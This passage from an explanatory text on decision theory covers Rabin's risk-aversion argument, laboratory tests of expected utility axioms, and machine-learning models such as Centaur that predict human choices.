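By the same reasoning, her utility falls faster as her losses grow, and losing $1,000 lowers it by more than 12*r*, which no possible gain can make up for.

Nobody behaves like this, so ordinary caution about small bets can't come from a utility function for total wealth. Prospect theory explains this caution by assuming that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, however rich the person is. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out in 2006 that the axioms of expected utility don't require utility to depend on total wealth. If utility depends on the gain or loss from each bet instead, a person values the bet the same way at every level of wealth, and Rabin's calculation doesn't apply. His result therefore counts against expected utility combined with the assumption that utility depends on total wealth, an assumption economists very often make.

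### Testing people one at a time

Many people violate independence in Allais's problems, but those choices don't show how much the violations matter in their other decisions. Economists can study this by letting people divide money between assets that each pay out in a different state of the world, and changing the prices many times. Afriat's efficiency score measures how much a person's budgets must be cut for her choices to fit some utility function. In 2020, Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou showed how to calculate the corresponding score for expected utility and several rival theories, without assuming that people dislike risk. As Fudenberg, Gao and Liang note, such studies compare people's scores with those of randomly generated choices, which helps detect tests that any choices would pass.

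Aluma Dembo, Shachar Kariv and colleagues used this approach in *Ever Since Allais* (2025) to test all the axioms on the same people, who chose between three assets. They distinguished violations of independence from violations of two more basic axioms, ordering and monotonicity. Ordering requires a person's choices to fit one consistent ranking, and monotonicity requires her not to pass up a clearly better lottery.

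Violations of monotonicity are easier to see with two assets. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a unit of the asset that pays in the first state costs $1, while a unit of the other costs $2. Someone buys 10 units of the first and 20 of the second for $50. She could have swapped the quantities to get the same lottery for $40, and spent the other $10 on more of both assets. No utility function or probability weights in prospect theory make her purchase sensible.

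For most subjects, Dembo and colleagues found that departures from independence were small compared with departures from ordering or monotonicity. For instance, a subject's budgets might have to be cut by 10% to make her choices consistent with ordering and monotonicity, and by a further 2% to make them consistent with expected utility. This is also a difficulty for prospect theory, which gives up independence but keeps the two axioms that such a subject violates more. The finding is compatible with Allais's results, because he chose his options to expose failures of independence, especially near certainty. Choices between assets at varying prices will seldom test independence near certainty as sharply.

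Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito tested Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which people supply their own probabilities. Their subjects were students in a laboratory and a large panel of Americans. Most people's choices were consistent with some utility function but not with subjective expected utility. When prices changed, most people moved their money in the direction the theory predicts, but not by enough to fully satisfy it.

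### Predictors that learn from data

A lookup table can show how much a theory misses only in situations researchers have already tested. Researchers can use machine learning to look for the regularities the theory misses, and can sometimes then express them in a short formula. Fudenberg and Liang describe one such case in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories* (2020). They trained an algorithm based on decision trees to predict first moves in 86 games, and it did better than the level-1 model. They found that in each of the 14 games that only the algorithm predicted correctly, people preferred an option whose average payoff was almost the same as that of the level-1 choice but whose payoffs varied less.

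This looked like a dislike of risk, so Fudenberg and Liang replaced each payoff *u* in the level-1 model with u^α. With this one extra parameter, the model predicted at least as well as the algorithm. It also fit made-up data poorly, with a restrictiveness of 0.91. They then used another algorithm to find new games in which people would be unlikely to follow the improved model. When they ran those games as an experiment, people mostly departed from it.

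Joshua Peterson and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale in 2021, with people's choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. With that much data, neural networks predicted choices better than prospect theory and other established theories. They also trained networks constrained to take the form of a theory, by learning a utility function and probability weights. They found that people's valuations depended on which gambles they were comparing, and that a mixture of two utility functions and two sets of probability weights captured much of the improvement in prediction. This model is longer than expected utility theory, but people can still read it.

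In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues extended the method to strategic games, using over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. A neural network again predicted better than the leading theories. They then modified the network to produce an interpretable model, in which people's ability to find a good reply and to reason about the other player depends on how complicated the game is. Theories that assume a fixed level of sophistication leave out this dependence. The new model still needs a learned measure of complexity, so it provides the general form of an explanation more than a short formula.

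An accurate predictor may do worse than a short formula when the task changes. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang cite work by Andrews and colleagues, who compared flexible black-box models with economic models in a setting much like the Zurich lotteries. The black-box models did worse than the economic models at predicting data from a different setting. This is one reason to prefer restrictive theories, because a very flexible model may learn details of one experiment that do not hold in the next.

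Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a much broader attempt. They further trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and on some tasks outside the areas covered in its training.

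Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose a particular option, and found that Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original task. It may therefore rely on statistical patterns learned from the transcripts rather than on the instructions, and those patterns could fail when the task changes more drastically.

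Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a short theory of how people choose between two products using ratings from several experts. The researchers asked another language model to suggest a strategy that people might be using, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. After they revised the strategy to account for those choices, it predicted about as well as Centaur. They did this for one of the 160 experiments, and had no comparably short theory for the rest.
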